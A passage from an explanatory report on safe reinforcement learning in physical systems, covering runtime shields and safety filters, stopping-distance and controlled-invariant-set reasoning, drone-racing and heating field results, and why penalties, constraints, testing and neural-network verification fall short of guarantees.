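# Safe reinforcement learning in physical systems: why continuous space and time make safety harder to enforce

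## What does it mean to enforce safety on a learning controller?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how such a program can learn, and later do its job, without ever causing certain kinds of harm. This matters most when the program controls a physical machine, such as a car, a robot or a power converter, because a bad trial can break something or hurt someone. One approach is to place a runtime enforcer between the program and the machine. The enforcer checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that could lead to harm.

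### The learning loop and the safety property

At each step, the learning program, usually called the agent or the learner, receives a description of the current situation (the state) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called its policy, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard formulation, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count more. Each state and action has a probability distribution over next states, but the agent doesn't know it at the start. It therefore has to explore, which means trying actions to find out what they do, including ones that look poor or that it has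 never taken.

A vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle. Its state is the gap d to the obstacle in metres and its speed v in metres per second. Its only two actions are to accelerate at A = 2 m/s² or brake at B = 4 m/s². A designer who wants short trips might reward speed. An agent that explores will eventually try accelerating everywhere, including ten metres in front of the obstacle, and nothing in the control loop prevents this.

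The vehicle and its software form a cyber-physical system, a physical process controlled by software. Its dynamics are the rule for how its state changes in response to actions and disturbances. Disturbances are outside influences that the controller does not choose, such as wind or a slippery road.

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Alshiekh and colleagues define it formally as a property for which every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make safe. Some safety properties forbid certain states, as in "the water level never falls below one litre". Others restrict sequences of events, as in "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". For the vehicle, it is enough to forbid states in which d is below zero. Unlike a penalty in the reward, a safety property can't be traded against gains elsewhere.

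### Systems that flow and jump

A hybrid system has some values that change in steps, such as those in software, and others that change continuously, such as position and temperature. The usual mathematical model for such a system is the hybrid automaton. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) explains the model with a thermostat.

The thermostat has two modes, Off and On, and one continuous variable, the temperature x. Each mode has its own differential equation. In Off the temperature falls according to dx/dt = −0.1x, and in On it changes according to dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x. A guard is a condition that determines when the automaton may jump from one mode to another. The heater may come on once x is below 19. Each mode also has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays in that mode. The invariant of Off is x ≥ 18, so the heater must come on at 18 degrees at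 the latest. If the temperature starts at 20 degrees with the heater off, it follows 20·e^(−0.1t). It passes 19 after about 0.51 units of time and reaches 18 after about 1.05, and the heater comes on between those two times. The heater may go off above 21 degrees and must go off at 22.

The automaton does not specify the exact moment of each jump, so it describes a whole family of behaviours, and a proof about the automaton covers all of them. A jump can also change the value of a variable. In the model of a bouncing ball, the velocity changes sign and decreases in magnitude when the ball hits the floor.

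A safety property can be expressed in the same model. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) takes the requirement that a thermostat keep the temperature between 15 and 25 degrees, and adds a mode called Fail, which the automaton enters on any violation and can never leave. Whether the thermostat is safe then becomes a question of reachability, that is, whether any run can reach Fail. With Henzinger's numbers none can, because the invariants keep the temperature between 18 and 22 degrees.

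Such an argument is only as good as its invariants, and it is easy to write an invariant that assumes what it should prove. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for a theorem prover, illustrates this with a cruise control that must not exceed a set speed. The first model lets the car move only while its speed is at or below the limit, so even a controller that always accelerates can be proved safe. The solution is to let the modelled car exceed the limit, then prove that the controller prevents it from doing so.

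### When it is too late to brake

The vehicle is a hybrid system too. While it accelerates, the gap shrinks at rate v and the speed grows at 2 m/s². While it brakes, the gap still shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at 4 m/s² until the vehicle stands still. (The model needs the invariant v ≥ 0, since brakes do not push a car backwards.)

How much room does it need? Quesel and colleagues derive the answer by integrating twice. A vehicle that brakes from speed v has speed v − Bt after t seconds, so it stops at t = v/B. The distance it covers in t seconds is vt − Bt²/2, and putting in the stopping time gives

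stopping distance = v²/B − v²/(2B) = v²/(2B).

At 10 m/s, with B = 4 m/s², the vehicle stops after 2.5 seconds and 12.5 metres. Doubling the speed to 20 m/s quadruples the stopping distance to 50 metres.

When the vehicle is 10 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, it has hit nothing, so the safety property holds. But even with full braking, it will hit the obstacle after about 1.4 seconds, at roughly 4.5 m/s. Until then the vehicle is not in an unsafe state, even though no action available to it can prevent the crash. At the same speed but 20 metres away, it could stop with 7.5 metres to spare.

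A controller cannot stay safe merely by avoiding forbidden states one step at a time. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that a rule which only keeps the system out of these states, called the failure set, may at some point become impossible to obey. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before there is anything abnormal to detect.

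They also work through a less obvious case, a hot-water tank whose level has to stay below 100 litres. The open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve has to keep its setting for three seconds after every switch. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but six litres may arrive before it can close again, which would bring the level to 100. An enforcer therefore has to block opening the valve whenever the level is above 93 litres.

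Terminology varies, which can mislead readers. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) explains that authors often define a "failure state" to include every state from which catastrophic failure is inevitable. By that definition, the vehicle at 10 metres has already failed. In this report, an unsafe state is one that itself violates the property, and states from which a violation has become unavoidable are a separate group.

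### Verifying, monitoring, enforcing

Engineers can address a safety property at different times. Verification before use means proving, for a model of the controller and the machine, that no run violates the property. Quesel and colleagues did this for an assistant that has to stop a car at a stop sign. Their controller may accelerate only while the distance to the sign exceeds v²/(2B), and may always brake. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses among the permitted actions, so it covers any controller that chooses only from them. Verifying a particular learned policy is a different problem, if only because the policy keeps changing while the agent learns.

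Monitoring, or runtime verification, observes a running system and reports violations, whereas enforcement changes the system's behaviour. Sarwar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an adaptive cruise control, a system that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The car drives at 10 m/s, 95 metres behind another car that keeps a steady 13.9 m/s, and the gap has to stay above 10 metres. A faulty controller issues too many commands to accelerate, and without intervention the gap eventually falls below the limit. A monitor would record that moment. The enforcer keeps the gap above 10 metres by delaying the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, dropping a later one, and inserting commands to cruise and then to decelerate at moments when the controller has issued nothing.

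An enforcer for a physical system needs a model of what the machine can still do. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that classical enforcers look only at the sequence of events so far and step in when the next event would violate the specification. Such an enforcer would step in only when the vehicle reached the obstacle, but at 10 m/s the vehicle has to start braking at least 12.5 metres before it.

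### Before or after the learner

Alshiekh and colleagues call such a component a shield and describe two places for it. A shield placed before the learner computes a list of safe actions at every step, and the learner chooses from that list. With the vehicle at 10 m/s and exactly 12.5 metres from the obstacle, the list contains only "brake". If the shield is placed after the learner, the learner chooses among all actions, and the shield passes on safe choices and replaces unsafe ones. For example, if the learner proposes to accelerate at 12.5 metres, the shield sends "brake" to the vehicle instead. Later authors call these arrangements pre-shields and post-shields, and the first is also known as action masking. Control engineers more often call an enforcer a "safety filter", as in the title of a review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), *The Safety Filter*.

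A shield placed before the learner only works if the learner can choose from a list of actions that changes from step to step. A shield placed after the learner doesn't require this, and it works even with a finished controller whose policy no longer changes and whose designers never planned for a shield. In a refinement of the second arrangement, the learner ranks actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

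The hard part of constructing a pre-shield or a post-shield is the same. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both from a single table of all permitted actions for every situation. A pre-shield provides the actions listed for the current situation, and a post-shield checks the proposed action against them.

### How much to forbid

For the vehicle, the stopping distance determines which actions belong in that table. The margin, m = d − v²/(2B), is the gap minus the stopping distance. While the vehicle brakes at B, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays constant. While it accelerates at A, the margin shrinks at rate v(1 + A/B), which is 15 m/s when the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s. A vehicle with a margin of zero or more can therefore keep it there indefinitely by braking.

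The states with m ≥ 0 form a controlled invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some choice of actions keeps the system inside forever. Many sets of harmless states lack this property. For example, the set of states at least five metres from an obstacle is not controlled invariant, because a vehicle five metres away and approaching at 10 m/s will leave the set at once, whichever action it takes. A controlled invariant set can also be very small, such as the single state in which the vehicle is standing still in front of the obstacle with its brakes on.

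The set m ≥ 0 is the largest set of states from which the crash can be avoided, because even full braking fails from every state outside it. *Safe Value Functions* calls this set the viability kernel, and other authors call it the maximal safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) connects it to the choice of actions. If an enforcer allows exactly those actions after which every possible next state is still in the set, the learner can still choose every policy that stays safe forever from every state in the set, and only those policies. Such an enforcer is maximally permissive, meaning that it forbids an action only if safety could no longer be guaranteed afterwards.

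Let the vehicle start 50 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s, with a learner that always asks for acceleration. The maximally permissive enforcer lets it accelerate for about 2.1 seconds. By then the speed is 14.1 m/s, the gap is 25 metres and the margin is zero. From there the enforcer allows only braking, and the vehicle comes to rest exactly at the obstacle. (This supposes an enforcer that watches without pause. One that decides only at intervals has to start braking earlier.)

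An enforcer is conservative if it also forbids actions that are safe. Suppose the designer assumes the brakes can deliver only 2 m/s². The enforcer then requires a gap of v²/4, which is 25 metres at 10 m/s, and it ends the acceleration after about 1.1 seconds, with 37.5 metres still to go. If the brakes actually deliver 4 m/s² and the vehicle keeps braking from that point, it stops almost 19 metres short. The cruise-control enforcer of Sarwar and colleagues also looks conservative, because it delayed the acceleration of a car that was 95 metres behind its leader and moving more slowly than the leader. The extreme case is an enforcer that always brakes, which is safe but makes the vehicle useless.

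Whether an enforcer is maximally permissive or conservative depends on the model of the machine. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only compared with other shields that must be safe in every environment the model allows. The shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in at least one environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far. The same action may be safe in the real environment. The enforcer that demands 25 metres at 10 m/s is maximally permissive if the designer knows only that the brakes deliver between 2 and 4 m/s², but it is conservative on a vehicle whose brakes always deliver 4 m/s².

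## Why use reinforcement learning in physical systems at all?

Engineers wouldn't need an enforcer if they could compute the best controller for a machine and prove it safe before use. They can do this for the vehicle and its obstacle, where the quickest way to come to rest at the obstacle is to accelerate until the margin reaches zero and then brake. Most real machines are more complicated, which is why engineers consider reinforcement learning for them.

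### When nobody can compute the best controller

Könighofer and colleagues give two reasons to let a controller learn. First, many optimisation problems for hybrid systems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance. Second, the parts of the dynamics that matter for good performance may be unknown before the machine runs.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example in which a player has to keep a ball bouncing for 120 seconds and decides every tenth of a second whether to hit it. A hit only works when the ball is at least four metres up, and each bounce takes away a random 3 to 15 percent of the ball's speed. The player loses 1 point for every hit and 1,000 points if the ball comes to rest. A reinforcement learner found a strategy that needs about 48 hits on average, which the researchers call near-optimal.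 Despite the large penalty, the strategy is unsafe because it can still let the ball come to rest. The researchers regard this as typical of reinforcement learning, which gives good average performance but guarantees nothing about the worst case.

Sometimes the best plan can be computed, but too slowly to use during operation. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) note in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* that planning a racing drone's fastest possible flight through a course takes hours when the calculation includes the drone's full dynamics. The plan therefore has to be ready before take-off.

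The second reason, unknown dynamics, can matter for performance even when it doesn't matter for safety. Suppose the vehicle's reward also penalizes electricity use. The most efficient way to drive then depends on the losses in the motor and the condition of the battery, which differ from one vehicle to the next. Its stopping distance with friction brakes depends on neither, so a designer may know enough to prevent a crash without knowing enough to make the vehicle drive well.

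### What a learner needs instead

A learner needs to be able to try actions and to receive a reward. One common method, the policy gradient, shows why it can do without equations for the machine. Let the policy π have adjustable parameters θ, and let it choose action u in state x with probability π(u | x). The probability of a whole run is a product of two kinds of factors: the policy's choices and the machine's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the machine's terms vanish when one differentiates with respect to θ. What remains is

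∇J(θ) = E[ Σ ∇ log π(u | x) · R ],

where J is the expected total reward, R is the total reward of a run, and the sum covers the steps of that run. The learner estimates this average from recorded runs and changes θ in the direction it gives, which makes the actions in high-reward runs more likely. As Song and colleagues point out, the formula doesn't contain the machine's dynamics at all.

The reward can also be cruder than the objectives conventional optimisation requires. Song and colleagues reward a drone at each step for the distance gained towards the next gate, subtract a small penalty for fast rotation, and add 10 points for finishing or subtract 10 for a collision. The drones in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) learned from a reward for winning, with no separate reward for flying fast, and then flew on real hardware without further training.

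People also hope that a learner will adapt as the machine or its surroundings change. A policy with fixed parameters can still respond to new conditions because it chooses each action from the current state. On one of Song and colleagues' flights, an old battery lost so much voltage that the drone's thrust dropped sharply, but the policy still completed all three laps, only more slowly. A controller may also continue to learn during operation, as in a heating experiment described below. This is more flexible, but it requires the controller to explore on the real machine.

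### Results on real hardware

Drone racing provides some of the clearest measurements of how well reinforcement learning performs in physical systems. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions using only its onboard sensors and computer. Its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent and four from collisions with a gate. Swift had no information about its opponent's position.

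Later work removed some of the favourable conditions. Swift's developers had collected data on the track with a motion-capture system, which tracks a drone from outside. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers banned external tracking and allowed only one camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning drone, from Delft, beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its best official time for two laps was 16.59 seconds, and the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. The record is incomplete, though, because the organisers' table has no finishing times for the three champions in their heats against the drone, or for either competitor in the final.

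But in the next edition, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat an autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers. Khaleej Times' Arabic-language report, *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, adds that the score was tied at four races each when the drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover.

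Learning itself may reduce collisions. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone-racing policy trained in simulation against a varied pool of opponents. Flying alone on a real track with motion capture, a drone using the policy finished three laps in 16.065 seconds, compared with 17.109 seconds for a five-time Swiss champion. In races between the champion and three drones flown by learned policies, those drones completed 91.67 percent of the race on average before finishing or crashing, compared with 58.33 percent for the champion. The champion's average comes from only four races.

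In simulation, training against varied opponents made collisions rarer but did not eliminate them. When four copies of a policy trained alone raced each other, they took the same line and collided at the first gate with a probability of 85 percent. Policies trained against varied opponents completed about 90 percent of a four-drone race, but only 56 percent of a race with eight drones, twice as many as in training.

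In fusion research, tokamaks confine hot plasma with magnetic coils. Plasma instabilities can grow within milliseconds, so the controller has to be fast and precise. Conventional controllers first reconstruct the plasma's state from magnetic measurements and then correct its shape. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) credits earlier work with a controller that skips the reconstruction and turns raw measurements directly into commands. Degrave and colleagues made this approach prominent with a 2022 paper in *Nature*. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites several later examples, including 2024 work on the HL-3 tokamak, a 2024 paper by Seo and colleagues on avoiding a plasma instability, a 2026 demonstration on DIII-D, and a 2026 study for the EXL-50U tokamak that used a simulator calibrated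 with experimental data.

### Where conventional control does as well or better

An engineer choosing a controller needs to compare reinforcement learning with its main alternative, model predictive control (MPC), not just with a human champion. At every step, MPC uses a model to predict how the machine will move over a short horizon, computes the best sequence of actions within the given limits, carries out the first action and then starts again. MPC can include a limit such as "the gap d must not fall below zero" directly in the calculation, whereas a reward can only penalise breaking it.

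Song and colleagues compared a learned policy with two MPC methods. Trajectory tracking follows a precomputed flight plan with fixed times, while contouring control follows a path and adjusts the timing itself. All three methods used the same simple model of the drone for design or training. The researchers then tested them on that model, on a more realistic simulation and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

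| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | none, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | none, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Both MPC methods were faster than the learned policy on the simple model when they succeeded, but on the real drone the learned policy was faster and crashed less often. The zero for trajectory tracking was measured with a version that demanded full thrust, which left none in reserve for correcting errors. Earlier researchers had made the method succeed on every flight by allowing less thrust, but the lap then took 6.12 seconds.

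Reinforcement learning had an advantage over MPC because it could maximise progress through the gates directly, without first turning the task into a trajectory that the real drone might be unable to follow. It was not the better optimiser, since MPC followed a fixed trajectory more closely when Song and colleagues gave both methods that task.

Some of the reported advantage of learning also comes from unequal comparisons. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) found that earlier studies often trained the learned controller on the test task but tuned the classical one by hand or for hovering. The researchers gave both controllers the same objective, flight tasks and information about the path ahead. The classical controller, which computes its corrections from a fixed formula, had only eight numbers to tune, while the learned policy trained for 200 million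 simulated steps. In simulated quadrotor flights, their average position errors were close, at 0.119 metres for the learned policy and 0.158 metres for the classical controller. The classical controller's error eventually fell to zero, while the learned policy retained a small error.

Learning still had a clear advantage when the drone had to move quickly. In a ball-catching test with about 0.8 seconds to reach the ball, the learned policy caught 65 percent of the balls and the classical controller caught 30 percent. With two seconds, the learned policy caught 99 percent and the classical controller 97 percent. For slow tasks, the classical controller therefore performs almost as well, and its behaviour is easier to analyse.

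Other comparisons have had similar results. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that MPC usually does better when the model is known, with costs lower by anywhere from under 4 percent to 16 percent in the studies it cites. Some authors found that reinforcement learning did better where models were poor, but according to the survey, they hadn't tried versions of MPC designed to tolerate model errors.

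Heating is a much slower control problem than flying. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) let reinforcement learning and model predictive control (MPC) each run a heat pump for a month in the same occupied house. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, MPC saved 18.1 percent of the energy and reinforcement learning 20.9 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 30.9 percent for MPC and 2.6 to 38.3 percent for reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that either saved more.

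The learner kept the house cooler, especially while it was first adapting, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. But it took less work to set up. The researchers estimate that setting up another house would take about six days with reinforcement learning and nine with MPC. The two methods needed similar amounts of data. For a system with gentle dynamics and a usable model, saving three days of engineering may be the best argument for reinforcement learning.

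### Training in simulation

All the learned racing policies described above that have published training methods began in a simulator. Guido de Croon, one of the Delft researchers, explains in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that reinforcement learning needs "millions of tries". A simulator makes these tries fast and harmless. Kunapuli and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated drones at once and completed their 200 million steps in about half an hour. A single real drone making 50 decisions per second would have to fly nonstop for more than six weeks to take as many steps, and it would crash often.

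A learner trained in a simulator does depend on a model, but the engineer only has to run that model, not solve its equations for the best controller. The simulator can therefore include jumps and random effects that would make an exact calculation impossible. Mulayim and colleagues point out that building an accurate simulator for every house would bring back the engineering work that learning was supposed to save. They instead trained their controller on past data from the house and let it continue learning there, which is why the occupants felt the cold.

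Any difference between the simulator and the real machine can turn a good policy into a bad one. Suppose the simulated vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², but the real brakes deliver only 3 m/s². A policy that never crashed in training has learned to brake from 10 m/s at the last possible moment, 12.5 metres from the obstacle. The real vehicle needs 16.7 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 5 m/s.

Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the real machine moving differently from the simulated one and its sensors giving noisier estimates of its state. To reduce both problems, they recorded errors in the drone's predicted motion and estimated position during flights on the real track, added models of those errors to the simulator, and trained the policy further. The tests by Song and colleagues and by Geles and colleagues largely avoided the sensor problem because motion capture supplied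 the drone's position.

Another remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy has to work across a range of machines. If the vehicle's simulated braking varies between 3 and 5 m/s² and the policy can't detect how strong the brakes are, it has to start braking 16.7 metres away to avoid every crash. It may not learn to do so, because a policy that occasionally crashes with weak brakes can still get a higher average reward by making shorter trips with strong ones.

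Randomisation can't make up for effects that the simulator leaves out, either. When Kunapuli and colleagues trained a policy without modelling motor delays and limits, its average position error in a simulation that included them was 0.856 metres. A classical controller tuned on the same simplified model had an error of 0.234 metres. With motor effects included in training, the learned policy's error fell to 0.164 metres, slightly below the classical controller's 0.183.

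For the Abu Dhabi race, Bahnam and colleagues varied most of the drone's parameters by 40 or 50 percent in training. Their most reliable policy succeeded on 88.4 percent of 43 real flights. A faster one, which won the time trial for autonomous drones, succeeded on five of seven. Both crashes happened because accelerations exceeded what the drone's sensor could measure, which corrupted its position estimate. Average lap times in simulation closely matched those on the real track, but crash rates matched less well because the simulator didn't accurately model the errors in camera-based position estimates that caused some of the real crashes.

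## Why enforce safety while the system runs?

The most reliable Delft policy failed on about one real flight in nine. A racing team can accept that because it loses only a drone in a crash, but an engineer who wants a learner to drive a car needs far more assurance. Without an enforcer, the engineer can discourage harm during training, test the policy, or prove it safe before use. These methods all help, but none protects a machine whose controller is still learning.

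### Penalties

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract points for it. But to a learner that maximises average reward, a penalty is only a price. Suppose that braking late saves the vehicle time worth g points per trip and causes a crash with probability p. If a crash costs P points, late braking raises the average reward whenever

g > pP.

In the bouncing-ball game of Brorholt and colleagues, the penalty for letting the ball come to rest is 1,000 times the penalty for hitting it. A strategy that lets the ball come to rest once in 600 games therefore scores better on average than one that never does, if it uses two fewer hits per game.

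A larger crash penalty lowers the risk worth taking, but it affects an update only if a recorded run includes a crash, because the learner estimates the policy gradient by averaging over recorded runs. If a policy crashes once in a million runs and the learner records a thousand runs per update, 99.9 percent of the updates contain no crash, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect them.

The learner also discovers a penalty only by causing the harm it punishes. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery drone to avoid another drone that was trying to hit it. Without a shield, the learner learned to avoid collisions only after many of them. In a second task, wind sometimes pushed the drone off course. Despite the penalty for hitting a building, the unshielded learner settled on the shortest and narrowest route, where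 the risk of a collision was relatively high. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent on slippery ground beside lava reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

### Constraints in training

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward and counts it separately. Each step has a cost c, and the learner maximises its expected reward subject to

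E[ Σ c ] ≤ B,

where B is a budget for the whole run. If a crash costs 1 and B is 0.01, the policy may crash once in 100 runs. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy can meet such a budget and still behave unsafely in short bursts.

Even with B set to zero, the learner can accept a policy that sometimes crashes. Costs can't be negative, so an expected cost of zero does mean that a crash has probability zero. But the learner has to estimate the expected cost from a limited number of runs, and a policy that crashes on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a crash.

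*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares two common methods of this kind with a learner whose shield hands control to a backup controller when necessary. The first, Lagrangian PPO, adds a self-adjusting penalty to proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. It maximises expected reward minus λ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds B, and it raises λ while the policy is over budget. The second, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), tries to choose each update so that the estimated cost stays within the budget. For five of the paper's ten simulated tasks, the table gives the estimated probability of staying safe at the end of training, followed by the average return (the total reward of a run).

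| Task | Lagrangian PPO | CPO | Shielded learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole 1: keep a pole upright on a cart | 0.910, 188 | 1.000, 200 | 1.000, 200 |
| Cart-pole 2: move the cart at a target speed | 0.811, 171 | 0.980, 152 | 1.000, 30.7 |
| Obstacle 1: steer around an obstacle | 1.000, 32.9 | 1.000, 32.5 | 1.000, 32.2 |
| Obstacle 2: the same, with the obstacle in a harder place | 0.000, 34.2 | 0.939, 15.3 | 1.000, 22.9 |
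| Road: reach a target within a speed limit | 0.000, 22.9 | 0.974, 22.9 | 1.000, 23.0 |

In both cart-pole tasks, the pole must not fall. The first task rewards exactly this, so safety and reward agree, and CPO did as well as the shielded learner. The second task rewards speed. There, both constrained methods earned far more reward than the shielded learner, but their final policies still let the pole fall in some runs. In the driving task, Lagrangian PPO broke the speed limit without gaining any reward by doing so.

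Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the comparison is not even-handed. Their shielded learner started with a backup controller and a set of states where it was known to be safe, whereas the constrained methods started with no information about the dynamics. The shielded learner also broke the rules early in training, before its model of the dynamics was accurate enough. The results come from only five training runs per method, but they are still good evidence that a policy trained under a constraint can have a substantial probability of causing harm after training ends.

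### Testing

An engineer could ignore how the policy came about and simply test it. Suppose the aim is to show that a controller causes less than one serious failure in a billion hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). For 95 percent confidence, the test has to be so long that a controller with λ = 10⁻⁹ would get through it without a failure only 5 percent of the time:

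e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3 billion hours.

That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 machines running nonstop. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Less ambitious targets are feasible, since 3,000 hours without a failure are enough to show a rate below one in 1,000 hours.

A count of hours without failure applies only to the policy that was running at the time. An update changes the network's weights, and any weight may affect the action in many states, so the old policy's record doesn't show that the new one would have run through the same hours without failure. If the policy is updated every hour, each version has at most an hour of evidence for its safety.

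Simulation is faster but still too slow. Kunapuli and colleagues simulated more than six weeks of flight in half an hour, but at that speed 3 billion hours would take about 150 years. More computers would shorten this, but the result would still be about the simulated drone. In the Abu Dhabi project, simulation predicted crash rates less accurately than lap times.

Machine-learning researchers have also developed ways to detect when a network may be unreliable, such as checking whether several networks trained for the same task disagree, or whether an input is unlike anything in the training data. According to the 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues, these methods, like testing, can often reveal failures but can't show that there are none. The networks may even agree on an unfamiliar input, in which case checking for disagreement gives no warning.

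### Proving the policy safe in advance

Unlike a test, a proof can cover infinitely many situations at once. For the vehicle, a tool might prove that the network chooses "brake" in every state with a speed of 10 m/s and a gap between 12.5 and 13 metres. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a yearly contest for tools that prove such statements. A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time, but loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

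The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but the statements to be verified about it cover only small changes to particular images. The networks related to control are much smaller. One from an aircraft collision-avoidance system has 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and one from a quadrotor benchmark has 275 parameters and six inputs. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

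When proving a controller safe, accounting for what happens after the network chooses an action is harder than dealing with the network's size, because controllers often don't need large networks. The quadrotor controller in *Closing the Loop* (2026) has three layers of 64 units, or roughly 9,300 parameters. A tool has to work out which actions the network may choose from a set of states and which states the machine may then reach. It then feeds those states back into the network and repeats the calculation for the whole period the proof must cover. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition for systems with such closed loops.

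Tools can rarely compute the exact set of reachable states, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. These extra states can accumulate from step to step until the set includes a forbidden state that the machine would never enter, and then the proof fails even though the controller is safe. *Closing the Loop* reduces the excess with branch and bound, which splits the set and treats the pieces separately. Halving the range of every variable gives four pieces for the vehicle, which has two variables, but 4,096 for a quadrotor with 12, so the tool has to choose carefully what to split.

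Some early methods avoided continuous sets by dividing the robot's surroundings into finitely many pieces. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), these methods provide strong guarantees, but it is usually unrealistic to assume that a finite model represents the surroundings accurately.

It helps to train the network with the proof in mind. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and a mathematical certificate together for a quadrotor model with ten state variables. The certificate shows that any two flights within a certain region draw closer together over time, so a drone that strays from its planned path returns to it. Their method can certify a ten-dimensional box by checking 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corner cases in parallel, and training and certification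 together took less than ten minutes. The proof covers how the drone follows a planned path, but it doesn't show that the path avoids obstacles.

If a proof takes ten minutes, an engineer can't verify every new version of a policy that updates every few seconds before putting it on the machine, though this would be reasonable for a policy that changes once a week. The learner also explores by trying random actions, which a proof about the network's normal choices doesn't cover. Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a learning system can't be verified upfront, even if it happens to be safe, because nobody knows its behaviour in advance.

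### Proving the enforcer safe instead

Runtime enforcement avoids this problem because the proof concerns the enforcer and not the learner. Let S be a set of harmless states, and let f(x, u, w) be the state that follows state x after action u and disturbance w. The enforcer permits u in state x only if f(x, u, w) lies in S for every disturbance w that the model allows. Two facts are then enough for a proof:

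1. The machine starts in S.
2. Every state in S has at least one permitted action.

The first action keeps the machine in S, so a permitted action exists at the second step, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. This argument doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds even if the learner is a huge network that changes after every step and chooses at random. According to the 2022 survey, formal methods usually treat the AI system as a black box that might even choose the most harmful action it can.

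For the vehicle, S is the set of states with a margin of zero or more. Braking is always permitted in these states, no matter how many times the policy is updated.

The proof can also leave out much of what the learner has to handle. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the work of building a shield depends on the safety rule and a coarse model of the surroundings, not on parts of the state that don't affect safety. A shield for the delivery drone, for example, can leave out the temperature and the destination.

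An engineer can still use penalties or constraints during training alongside the enforcer. Tomashevskiy describes these methods as complementary because constrained training makes unsafe proposals rarer and a runtime filter blocks the rest.

### A game against the environment

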